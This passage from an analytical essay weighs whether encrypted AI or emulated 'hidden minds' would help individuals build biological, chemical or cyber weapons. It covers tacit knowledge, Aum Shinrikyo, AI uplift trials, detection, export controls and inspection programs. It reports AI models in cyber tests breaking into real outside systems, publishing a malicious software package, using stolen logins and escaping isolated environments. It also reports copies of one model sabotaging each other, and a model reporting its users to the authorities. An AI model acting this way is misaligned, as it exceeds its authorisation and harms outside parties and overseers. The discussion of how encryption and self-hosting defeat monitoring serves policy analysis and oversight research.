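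This makes less difference to governments than to individuals and small groups. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the project went on without him. A state at war can usually replace people who refuse, but a murderous individual or a small cult can't, and the difficulty of finding skilled helpers has probably been one of the better protections against them. A hidden mind could give them something like a state's research staff. More people could then attempt a catastrophe, which raises p in the inequality for oversight.

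Copies of a model do not necessarily cooperate, however. Anthropic gave three agents running the same model conflicting instructions about one piece of software, without telling them about each other. They sabotaged one another, disabling accounts and writing programs to shut down each other's work. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, but older ones often ended the conflict through sabotage or failed to resolve it. The agents in the proof projects worked together because they had a common task, so a team of copies designing weapons would probably need clear direction from Ben or a leading copy.

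If the mind refuses to make weapons, a thousand copies will refuse too, unless Ben can change it. Whether he can depends on who holds the key. In Christiano's sealed home the host has no key, so a digital Ann could keep refusing, provided that Ben couldn't rewind her. If Ben rents a data centre and holds the key himself, encryption doesn't protect the mind from him. He can alter it until it agrees, and nobody at the data centre will be able to tell.

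## Autonomy: what stands between a design and a weapon

Suppose Ben's altered mind agrees to help and, after a month of encrypted work, gives him a complete design. What he has to do next depends on the kind of weapon. A design for a poison or a germ is a set of instructions that a person with equipment and materials still has to carry out. A design for an attack on a computer system is a program, which is itself the weapon once it works. A hidden mind without human help might therefore be able to finish a program but not produce a germ.

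### Skill that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice, often alongside someone who already has it, and rarely write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that it is a major obstacle to biological weapons. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and found that such programmes were slow, expensive and usually disappointing, however much their sponsors spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so written instructions leave out much of what makes a procedure work. In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded that even a programme with the right information and experts could fail, and that much depended on how well its scientists shared their practices and learned from one another.

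This is a problem even for a hidden mind that has the skill. An emulation of an experienced scientist would remember how to do the work but would have no hands, so it would have to explain everything to Ben in words, which convey tacit knowledge badly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect AI to remove the barrier. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, new tools need new expertise to run them. The record so far supports her. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technique after another would make biological weapons easy to produce, and none has. But an AI system might supply some of the expertise needed to use a new tool, which no earlier technique could do.

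### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group with money and scientists that tried to make weapons of mass destruction. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs its weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes that study's findings on the biological programme.

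By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons near targets that included the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Apparently nobody fell ill. The cult had made perhaps 450 metric tons of one liquid, but the mice it tested the liquid on stayed healthy, and a member who slipped into a tank and nearly drowned showed no symptoms.

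Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous organism. He expects it would have failed even with one, because several more obstacles remained.

The cult went ahead even though its tests on mice had given it good reason to think its product was harmless, so a competent adviser who told it the same thing might not have changed its mind. Bleek blames the failure about as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group may be less inept. A hidden mind could make a group less inept by being patient and methodical, which Aum was not, provided that the members did what it told them.

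Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, explained the difference when he presented the study. Growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", he said, whereas somebody with suitable training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. The need for tacit knowledge therefore gives less protection against a poison like Ann's than against a germ. Even so, the sarin attacks fell far short of the cult's hope of hastening the end of the world.

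### Beginners with a chatbot

Aum had no AI to advise it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps beginners. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants had five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use.

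Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not significant.

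Some results suggested that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps in the work, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

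The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants also did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a beginner could manage alone.

The trial's models are also out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a June 2026 model that beat every model the group had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge. Beginners are also the least able to notice when a model is wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could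 support the development of biological weapons. The trial is a poor guide to what trained people, whom an overseer would worry about most, could do with a 2026 model.

### Finding out which designs work

A hidden mind might invent things as well as give good advice, but an inventor often can't tell which inventions work without trying them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, gives a peaceful example. The company asked general-purpose models to design proteins, including small ones that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Researchers usually rely on specialised biology software for this, but the GPT-6 models used reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, but until then nobody could be sure that any of the designs worked.

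Suppose 11% of a mind's designs bind to their target. That rate is usable when tests are cheap, because testing 26 designs gives a 95% chance that at least one binds (1 − 0.89^26). But a medicine has to do more than bind. If it needed three properties, each with an independent 11% chance, only about one design in 750 would have all three, and a 95% chance of success would take about 2,250 tests. The more a product has to do, the more its inventor depends on a laboratory, unless the designs get much better.

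Specialised design systems are getting better. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* describes one whose antibody designs worked 16% of the time, more than a hundred times the rate of earlier computational methods. Going from design to laboratory test took less than two weeks.

 

Anthropic's models did better still in August 2026, though the results are not directly comparable because the targets were different. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and that 354 of 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound to their targets. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

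How Anthropic got this result bears on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that new tools need new experts. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put the working knowledge of such a project into a single prompt, and Claude then ran the specialist design software itself. So at least some expertise that only people used to have can be written down, and an AI system can then supply it to anyone. However, this was expertise in using software, which is probably easier to write down than a feel for growing bacteria, and Claude still needed the two companies to make the proteins.

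### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for the help its models could give with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

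In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

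Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic has also changed the threshold for new weapons, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, so older verdicts may not mean quite the same thing as recent ones.

The trial, in which AI made no significant difference, does not necessarily contradict the CB-1 verdict, because its models were about a year older and a person with a basic technical background may know more than its participants did. The disagreement over CB-2 is deeper. Anthropic treats expert talent as the limiting factor for new weapons, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that programmes full of experts still failed. If she is right, a hidden mind could pass CB-2 and its owner could still fail to build a working weapon.

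### The work that thought cannot hurry

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job is of limited use if the rest takes as long as before. Suppose that laboratory work takes up a share f of a project's time, and that a mind does everything else s times as fast as people would. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

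If a project would take five years and one-fifth of it is laboratory work that nobody can hurry, it consists of 12 months in the laboratory and 48 months of thinking. A mind that thinks ten times as fast as people cuts the 48 months to 4.8, so the project takes 16.8 months and goes 3.6 times as fast. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the thinking in a day and a half, but the project still takes just over a year. Even infinitely fast thought would make the project only five times as fast, or twice as fast if laboratory work took up half of it.

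Nobody has published a reliable value of f for a secret weapons project, and f would vary with the mind doing the work. A clever mind could need fewer experiments by choosing more informative ones, while a mind with poor judgement could waste months on designs that fail. There is some evidence from ordinary biology for the first possibility. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments.

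Robots could reduce the laboratory's share more directly. If they did the work four times as fast as people, the 12 months in the example would become three, and the limit would rise from five to 20. In one early version, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks to try to make proteins more cheaply. The model proposed a batch of experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. The cycle ran six times.

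The researchers had picked an easy case. Their test protein glows green, which gives a quick, clear signal, but results in biology are usually hard to verify, as Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures, according to The Decoder. When the team tried twelve other proteins, only six showed up in a standard test. One coding error produced a plate with no protein. Robots that work through the night still cannot make cells grow much faster, so some of the delay would remain even in a perfect robotic laboratory.

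For a hidden mind, the speed of such a laboratory may matter less than its ability to do physical work. The mind would not have to teach Ben anything, because engineers have already built some of the necessary skill into the machines. At present, though, a robotic laboratory usually belongs to a company, which can check its customers' orders and refuse them. The physical barrier would be much weaker if individuals could buy laboratories that needed no staff.

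### Weapons made of code

An attack on software involves hardly any of this. It needs no supplier, no delivery and no practice on Ben's part. A hidden mind can often test a program on the same computer it used to write it, so f is close to zero and faster thought leads almost directly to faster results.

AI companies' assessments reflect this difference. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws unknown to the developers. As of November, Anthropic still placed its strongest released model below its upper threshold for biology. The two companies define their thresholds differently, but their assessments differ in the direction Amdahl's law would suggest.

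In 2026, models also broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's assessment covers four such incidents. In each, the company or its partner had set a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time and got into outsiders' systems. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

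Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide what they did. The harm also fell far short of a catastrophe. In another incident, a model copied users' data and deleted records, but nobody lost power or water. The incidents are still strong evidence about autonomy, because the models went from an instruction to a real break-in without human help.

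The incidents are also evidence of what encryption would take away. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 records of what its models had written and done, and later widened the search to about 481 million. If the models had been running as encrypted minds, the company would have had no records to search. The victims might have noticed something, but they would have had to trace the attack themselves.

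Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is plausible when a connection is left open by mistake, but isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had disclosed, nine days earlier, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Sometimes people also open the connection on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions online.

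### The way out

An encrypted mind's thoughts have no effect on the outside world until something leaves the computer. Even in Christiano's sealed home, the output passes through the host's machines, so the host can decide whether to send it on. A mind with no output channel could not harm anyone outside, but it would also be useless to its owner and cut off from its friends.

Narrowing the channel doesn't help much. Twenty pages of text take up perhaps 20,000 bytes when compressed. If a host allowed its occupant only one 140-byte message a minute, the occupant could send all twenty pages in under two and a half hours.

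For a physical weapon, those twenty pages are closer to the start of the work than to the end. Somebody still has to obtain materials, learn the work, and make and test the weapon, and each step gives other people a chance to notice or refuse. A government could therefore leave the mind's thoughts private and concentrate on suppliers and laboratories. This supports the case for privacy, though less for poisons than for germs, and it depends on somebody paying attention. After one of Aum's releases, neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

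A cyberweapon may need no further step after the program is written. A mind with a live internet connection can launch an attack as soon as it finishes the program, and the last chance to stop it is at the connection or at the target. An overseer would therefore have good reason to require that hidden minds with strong hacking skills run without a live connection, or with one that somebody else controls. The overseer could check this without reading any thoughts, for instance by inspecting a data centre's wiring or monitoring its outgoing traffic.

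Such a rule would guard against a mind that acts without its owner's consent, as the models did in Anthropic's tests. It would do little to stop Ben, who can copy the finished program onto a memory stick and launch it from somewhere else. The remaining defence against a willing owner is to fix the target's flaws first, and other AI systems can help with that.

The rule would also be close to solitary confinement for an emulated person, though an AI tool loses little by working offline. The host could forbid live connections but let the digital Ann exchange letters with a delay. She could then keep her friends and could not steer an attack from moment to moment, but she could still send a small program in a letter.

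## Detection: what investigators lose and what they keep

Before Ben can launch anything, he has to obtain a mind and find somewhere to run it, and for a poison or a germ he also has to buy supplies. Privacy advocates who think the police can manage without reading people's messages rely on the traces such steps leave. The law professor Peter Swire, who sat on the presidential review group that examined the NSA's telephone records, has argued since 2011 that such traces are more plentiful than ever.

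### The golden age of surveillance

Swire and Ahmad (2011), in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'*, agreed with the FBI that investigators had lost some wiretaps to encryption, but argued that they had gained far more from other changes. A mobile phone shows where its owner has been. Records of calls, emails and texts show whom a suspect knows, which is often at least as useful as what was said. Banks, hospitals, advertisers and data brokers keep detailed files on nearly everyone. Swire and Ahmad imagined an agency choosing between its powers of the 1990s, with readable wiretaps, and its powers of 2011, with a few wiretaps unreadable but all the new data available. They thought 2011 was clearly better, and suggested that officials complain anyway because people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

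They also cited wiretap statistics from 2010, when American courts issued 3,194 wiretap orders. Police encountered encryption in six cases and recovered the plaintext every time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because police have little reason to request a wiretap if they expect to be unable to read what it intercepts.

Swire (2015), in *Testimony by Peter Swire*, gave a Senate committee more examples. Many phones copy their contents to a cloud provider that can read them, and many owners don't set a passcode. Prosecutors can also offer one conspirator immunity in exchange for opening the group's messages. Swire also questioned whether encrypted texts were a loss at all. Twenty years earlier, people had mostly spoken in person or on untapped telephones and left no record of what they said, while an encrypted text at least leaves a record of who wrote to whom.

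One of his predictions was wrong. He doubted that end-to-end encryption would ever become widespread, since users who lose their keys lose their messages, but WhatsApp finished introducing it for about a billion people nine months later. He still defends the argument. In July 2026 Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter published the law article on the third round of the dispute, whose abstract Schneier posted. They conclude that the golden age has survived end-to-end encryption, and distinguish five ways in which such encryption works in practice. A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists them:

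- encryption that nobody but the sender and recipient can undo
- encrypted messages with a cloud backup
- software that runs on a company's servers
- a phone that scans messages before encrypting them
- the "ghost" proposal, in which the company secretly adds the police to a conversation

Only the first leaves investigators with no way to get the content except from the people involved or their devices. Even then, they should have metadata. *Don't Panic* (2016), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that most metadata is likely to stay readable because telephone and email systems need it to work.

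### One mind with no correspondents

Swire's examples all involve a suspect who has a phone and knows people. Suppose instead that an encrypted mind works alone on a private server and contacts no one until it has finished its design.

| Source of evidence | Human plotters | Lone encrypted mind |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Shows who contacted whom | None until the mind sends something |
| Location | Phones track each member | One fixed address |
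| Backups | A cloud provider can often read them | Encrypted, like the mind |
| Seized devices | Police can often unlock them | Unreadable without a key |
| Commercial records | Travel, purchases, bank accounts | Hardware, electricity, rent |
| Informants | Any member, friend or relative | Nobody who knows the plan |

Commercial records are the only source that investigators keep more or less intact. A mind with all the skills it needs doesn't have to contact anyone, so there is no metadata to collect. Phone location data can place a suspect at the scene of a crime because people move around, but the address of a server that never moves is of very little use to an investigator.

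Most hidden minds would have an owner, however, and Ben still carries a phone and uses a bank. The golden-age argument applies to him almost as well as to anyone else, except that he no longer needs colleagues. Ten people who all work with one another form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair may leave a trail of calls and messages. An investigator who suspects one of the ten can follow those trails to the other nine. If Ben replaces the other nine with a digital mind, none of those 45 trails exists, and the friends whom the investigator can still find know nothing about his work.

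Ben's use of a rented mind may also be hard to trace. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, which Swire co-wrote, describes one reason. Requests to Meta's Incognito Chat pass through a relay run by another company, which can see who the user is but not what they sent. Meta receives the encrypted request without learning who sent it. To match Ben with a particular session, an investigator would need records from both companies, and neither could supply the conversation, because the enclave deletes it. Investigators can therefore lose some metadata as well as the content, although Swire told the Senate in 2015 that methods of hiding metadata lagged far behind encryption.

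### How plots come to light

In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom and colleagues studied 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots. In 2005, for example, police in Torrance, California, were investigating petrol station robberies when one of the robbers dropped a mobile phone. The phone led them to a group that was stealing money to pay for attacks on military and Jewish sites.

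This supports Swire, since most discoveries did not begin with an intercepted message. It is less reassuring about minds, because the police and public noticed people's purchases, training, talk and other crimes. Ben would still do some of these things for a physical weapon, but he might do none of them for a cyberweapon.

Strom and colleagues also found that people acting alone carried out their plots nearly twice as often as groups did. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of attack loners choose, because a shooting needs less preparation than a bombing. The study relied on public sources, so it would have missed plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. But the result is consistent with accomplices being a liability.

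### A formula for leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how large that liability is. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that thousands of scientists could not have kept a faked moon landing secret. He gave the chance L that a secret has leaked after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them gives it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps it for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N keep it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them gives it away is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes treats as the yearly rate of leaks.

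He estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest value of p, about 4 in a million, and the FBI scandal the highest, about 245 in a million. The table shows the chance of a leak within ten years for each value.

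| People who know | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.24% |

Three days after the original paper appeared, a reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that its formula fails when the number of conspirators changes. Grimes had calculated the risk as if the group had always been as small as it was at the end. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halved every ten years, his chart showed the chance of exposure peaking at 12% after 14 years and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced t × φ with a running total of the yearly rates. This puts the chance in that example at about 20% after 14 years, eventually levelling off near 30%. The paper's table is unaffected because it assumes the number of conspirators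 stays constant.

Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula also implies that even a million gossips would have only a 63% chance of revealing a secret in the first year. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t) avoids this and gives almost the same results for small groups.

The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three examples, none of them small and none still secret, and that he guessed how many people knew. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though Robbins thinks the real number might have been in the tens. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers to make p as low as possible, which favours the conspirators. That is cautious when the aim is to debunk a conspiracy theory, but an overseer needs a realistic estimate of how likely a leak is.

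If only 30 people knew about PRISM, p rises to about 0.4% a year. One person would then have a 4% chance of giving the secret away within ten years, a thousand times the lowest figure in the table. Because the estimates vary so widely, the formula can't reliably predict when a particular secret will come out, but under all of them a single conspirator is unlikely to leak.

Large weapons programmes have also kept secrets for a long time. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons organisation, employed perhaps 30,000 people and operated for about 15 years before one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described it to the British. A secret shared by that many people has an 82% chance of leaking within 15 years at Grimes's lowest p, and a 95% chance of leaking within three years at his highest. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, so the true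 N was smaller. Accomplices therefore give investigators a chance of learning about a plot, but the leak may not come before the attack.

### Loners

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, lived alone in a cabin in Montana and told nobody what he was doing. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI's search was among the longest and most expensive in its history. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed a long essay that Kaczynski had demanded newspapers publish. His brother David recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing and told the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

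Privacy advocates can point out that the police caught Ted Kaczynski, a careful loner, without reading his mind or his mail. But they caught him only after a 17-year bombing campaign, because he insisted on publishing and had a brother who knew how he wrote. A relative might also recognize an emulated person's writing. An AI system's style would at most reveal which model had written something, and thousands of people might be running that model.

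Bruce Ivins is a closer parallel to a hidden weapon designer, because he was an expert. The FBI concluded that Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army, acted alone in mailing the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Investigators relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask in his laboratory, though a scientific panel later judged that the tests were not conclusive on their own. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. As with laboratories and suppliers, the spores gave investigators something physical to trace.

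In both cases investigators got the evidence after the attacks. Society could survive that delay because neither man could kill very many people at a time. If a hidden mind could help one person kill a million, catching that person 17 years later, or even the next day, would be too late to prevent those deaths.

### Whether a copy would inform

Grimes's formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, but if Ben uses a thousand copies of a mind as accomplices, they all start with the same loyalties. If every copy would always make the same choice, a thousand of them are no more likely to inform on Ben than one.

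The copies would probably not be quite so uniform. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies that work on different tasks have different experiences. Suppose a mind has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding to inform on Ben each time he runs it. In a thousand independent runs, the chance that at least one copy decides to inform is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Copies can therefore count as accomplices only if their willingness to help varies by chance from run to run.

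Some AI systems have tried to report their users. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing by its users. The testers had given it access to email and told it to act boldly. These tests don't show that a mind Ben had chosen or altered for obedience would do the same.

A copy that decides to inform on Ben also needs a way to reach someone. If he holds the key and controls the connection, he can read the message, delete the copy and start again from an earlier state. A human accomplice who changes their mind can walk to a police station, but a hidden copy can inform only if its messages leave by a route that Ben can't block. Most copies would therefore be much less useful to investigators than human accomplices.

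### Software crosses borders

The losses described so far favour the overseer's side of the argument, because investigators would have less evidence. Overseers may also have an advantage they lacked in the 1990s. Export controls could not keep encryption software from determined users, though Vermeer thinks they probably slowed its spread among everyone else, while reducing American firms' sales and weakening security at home. Some products included a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, and researchers were still finding security flaws connected with it in 2023.

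A trained AI model is also software. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Storing them on floppy disks like the one Phil Karn was not allowed to export would take about a million disks.

In June 2026 the United States nevertheless tried to control a model directly. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call this order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model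 for anyone to download, and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. The government reversed the order by the beginning of July.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the Chinese release as the market's response and argue that denial doesn't work. Z.ai must have trained its model long before the order, so the order can have affected only when the model was released and how it was advertised. But the same happened with encryption, where foreign products already existed when Washington tried to restrict American ones.

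In the 1990s, foreign encryption products seemed to be as strong as American ones, but downloadable models are still somewhat weaker than the best closed models, which limits the comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report tests of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. On 41 harder tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. A government that restricts a dangerous model can therefore expect about half a year before someone can download a model of similar ability.

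### Hardware is easier to find

Vermeer's report for RAND rates four earlier technologies on whether they involve physical assets that a government can control. It concludes that nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering do, but encryption does not. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Efforts to stop their spread have concentrated on things inspectors can monitor, such as uranium and plutonium, missiles and test explosions.

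Vermeer did not rate AI, but the most capable models need expensive hardware that is concentrated in a few places. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Epoch AI's finding that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. An overseer could therefore track most of the relevant machines with the cooperation of two governments. The same approach would have been hopeless for encryption software in the 1990s.

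Keeping track of all the chips is harder. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months by falsifying shipping papers, until the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips. The US government has continued to tighten the rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it has since November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China.

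Whether anybody would notice a hidden mind depends on how many chips it needs. One H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 18 chips just to hold Kimi K3. They use around 13 kilowatts at full power, about as much as ten American homes. An overseer might detect a warehouse full of these chips from its electricity use, but could easily miss 18 in the back room of an office. Kimi K3 is probably not a weapon-capable mind, and nobody knows how much hardware an emulated human brain would need. Still, a large team of copies would probably be easier to detect than a single mind.

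Homomorphic encryption can hide a model's thoughts more securely than a secure enclave can, but for now it makes the model itself almost impossible to hide. An enclave slows a model by only a few per cent, so a model that needs 18 chips still needs about 18. Homomorphic encryption currently makes the same work roughly 10,000 times as demanding, so the owner would need about 180,000 chips to do it in the same time, even if the work divided up perfectly. Those chips would draw about 126 megawatts, as much as 100,000 homes.

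### How long the hardware will stay visible

Vermeer warned that controls on hardware may stop working if people can create dangerous models with ordinary computers. That might happen quickly, judging by Epoch AI's figures. According to the research Gomes cites, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today, like Anthropic's attack on HAWK, would cost less than $600 in two years.

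Gomes quotes a separate estimate that hardware costs fall about 30% a year, so most of this saving comes from better software and smaller models. The difference matters if the savings cannot continue at the same pace. Suppose the first weapon-capable mind needs $100 million of hardware, and an overseer reliably notices any installation worth more than $1 million. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops below that threshold in less than two years. If only the hardware gets cheaper, by 30% a year, this takes about 13 years.

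Small models are already easy to hide. Gomes notes that free programs let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see them, and that restricting access can push people to do this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models while they run, mostly through the companies that host them. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but it works only if the company cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A private owner could also avoid a cloud company's checks by running the model on their own server, which wouldn't require a state's skills.

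Ansari also describes a trend in which a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by thinking for longer or trying a problem many times. This lets developers avoid rules that apply only to large training runs, but the model needs more computing power while it works. That extra computing could make a mind that relied on this method easier for overseers to detect.

Overseers therefore have an advantage over the police of the 1990s, but it is temporary and applies best to large groups of minds. While it lasts, they could fix weaknesses in software and improve the screening of laboratory orders, both of which would still help once the hardware became too small to find. Even while the hardware is large, overseers who find it learn only where a mind might be running. A data centre used to design a poison looks much like one used to design a medicine, and overseers can't tell them apart by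 their electricity use.

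## Whether inspecting minds would repeat the faults of key escrow

An overseer needs some information from the minds running in a data centre to learn whether they are designing a poison or a medicine. Key escrow would give an official the key, and with it everything in those minds. Most of the engineers' objections, from corrupt insiders to stolen keys, arise because somebody holds a key or the plaintext. Nobody would need to hold either if a program could inspect the minds and report only its conclusion.

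### A search with a one-word result

In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel illustrated this kind of search with a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer without a dog can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a trained dog, the officer finds out whether there is a bomb and opens the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

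Software can screen data in a similar way. Garfinkel describes police looking for someone who robbed three banks. Ordinarily they would collect the records of the phone towers near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for a name that appears in all three sets. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data, so the police would receive only the one or two names that appear in all three sets.

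Bostrom and Shulman apply the idea to digital minds. Their inspector is a digital mind with full access to a private computer. It reports whether criminal activity is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection, so nothing legitimately private gets out. They add that its source code might be open, so that everyone concerned could check how it works.

They do not explain how the inspector would get into a mind that its host can't read, but Christiano's sealed home suggests a way. The home's controller already decrypts the person's state, S[t], at every step in order to run it. An engineer could put an inspection program, I, inside the same controller, where it would compute

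verdict[t] = I(S[t])

An inspection would then go as follows.

1. The overseer and the people who speak for digital minds agree on the inspector's code.
2. An engineer builds that code into the controller before the mind moves in.
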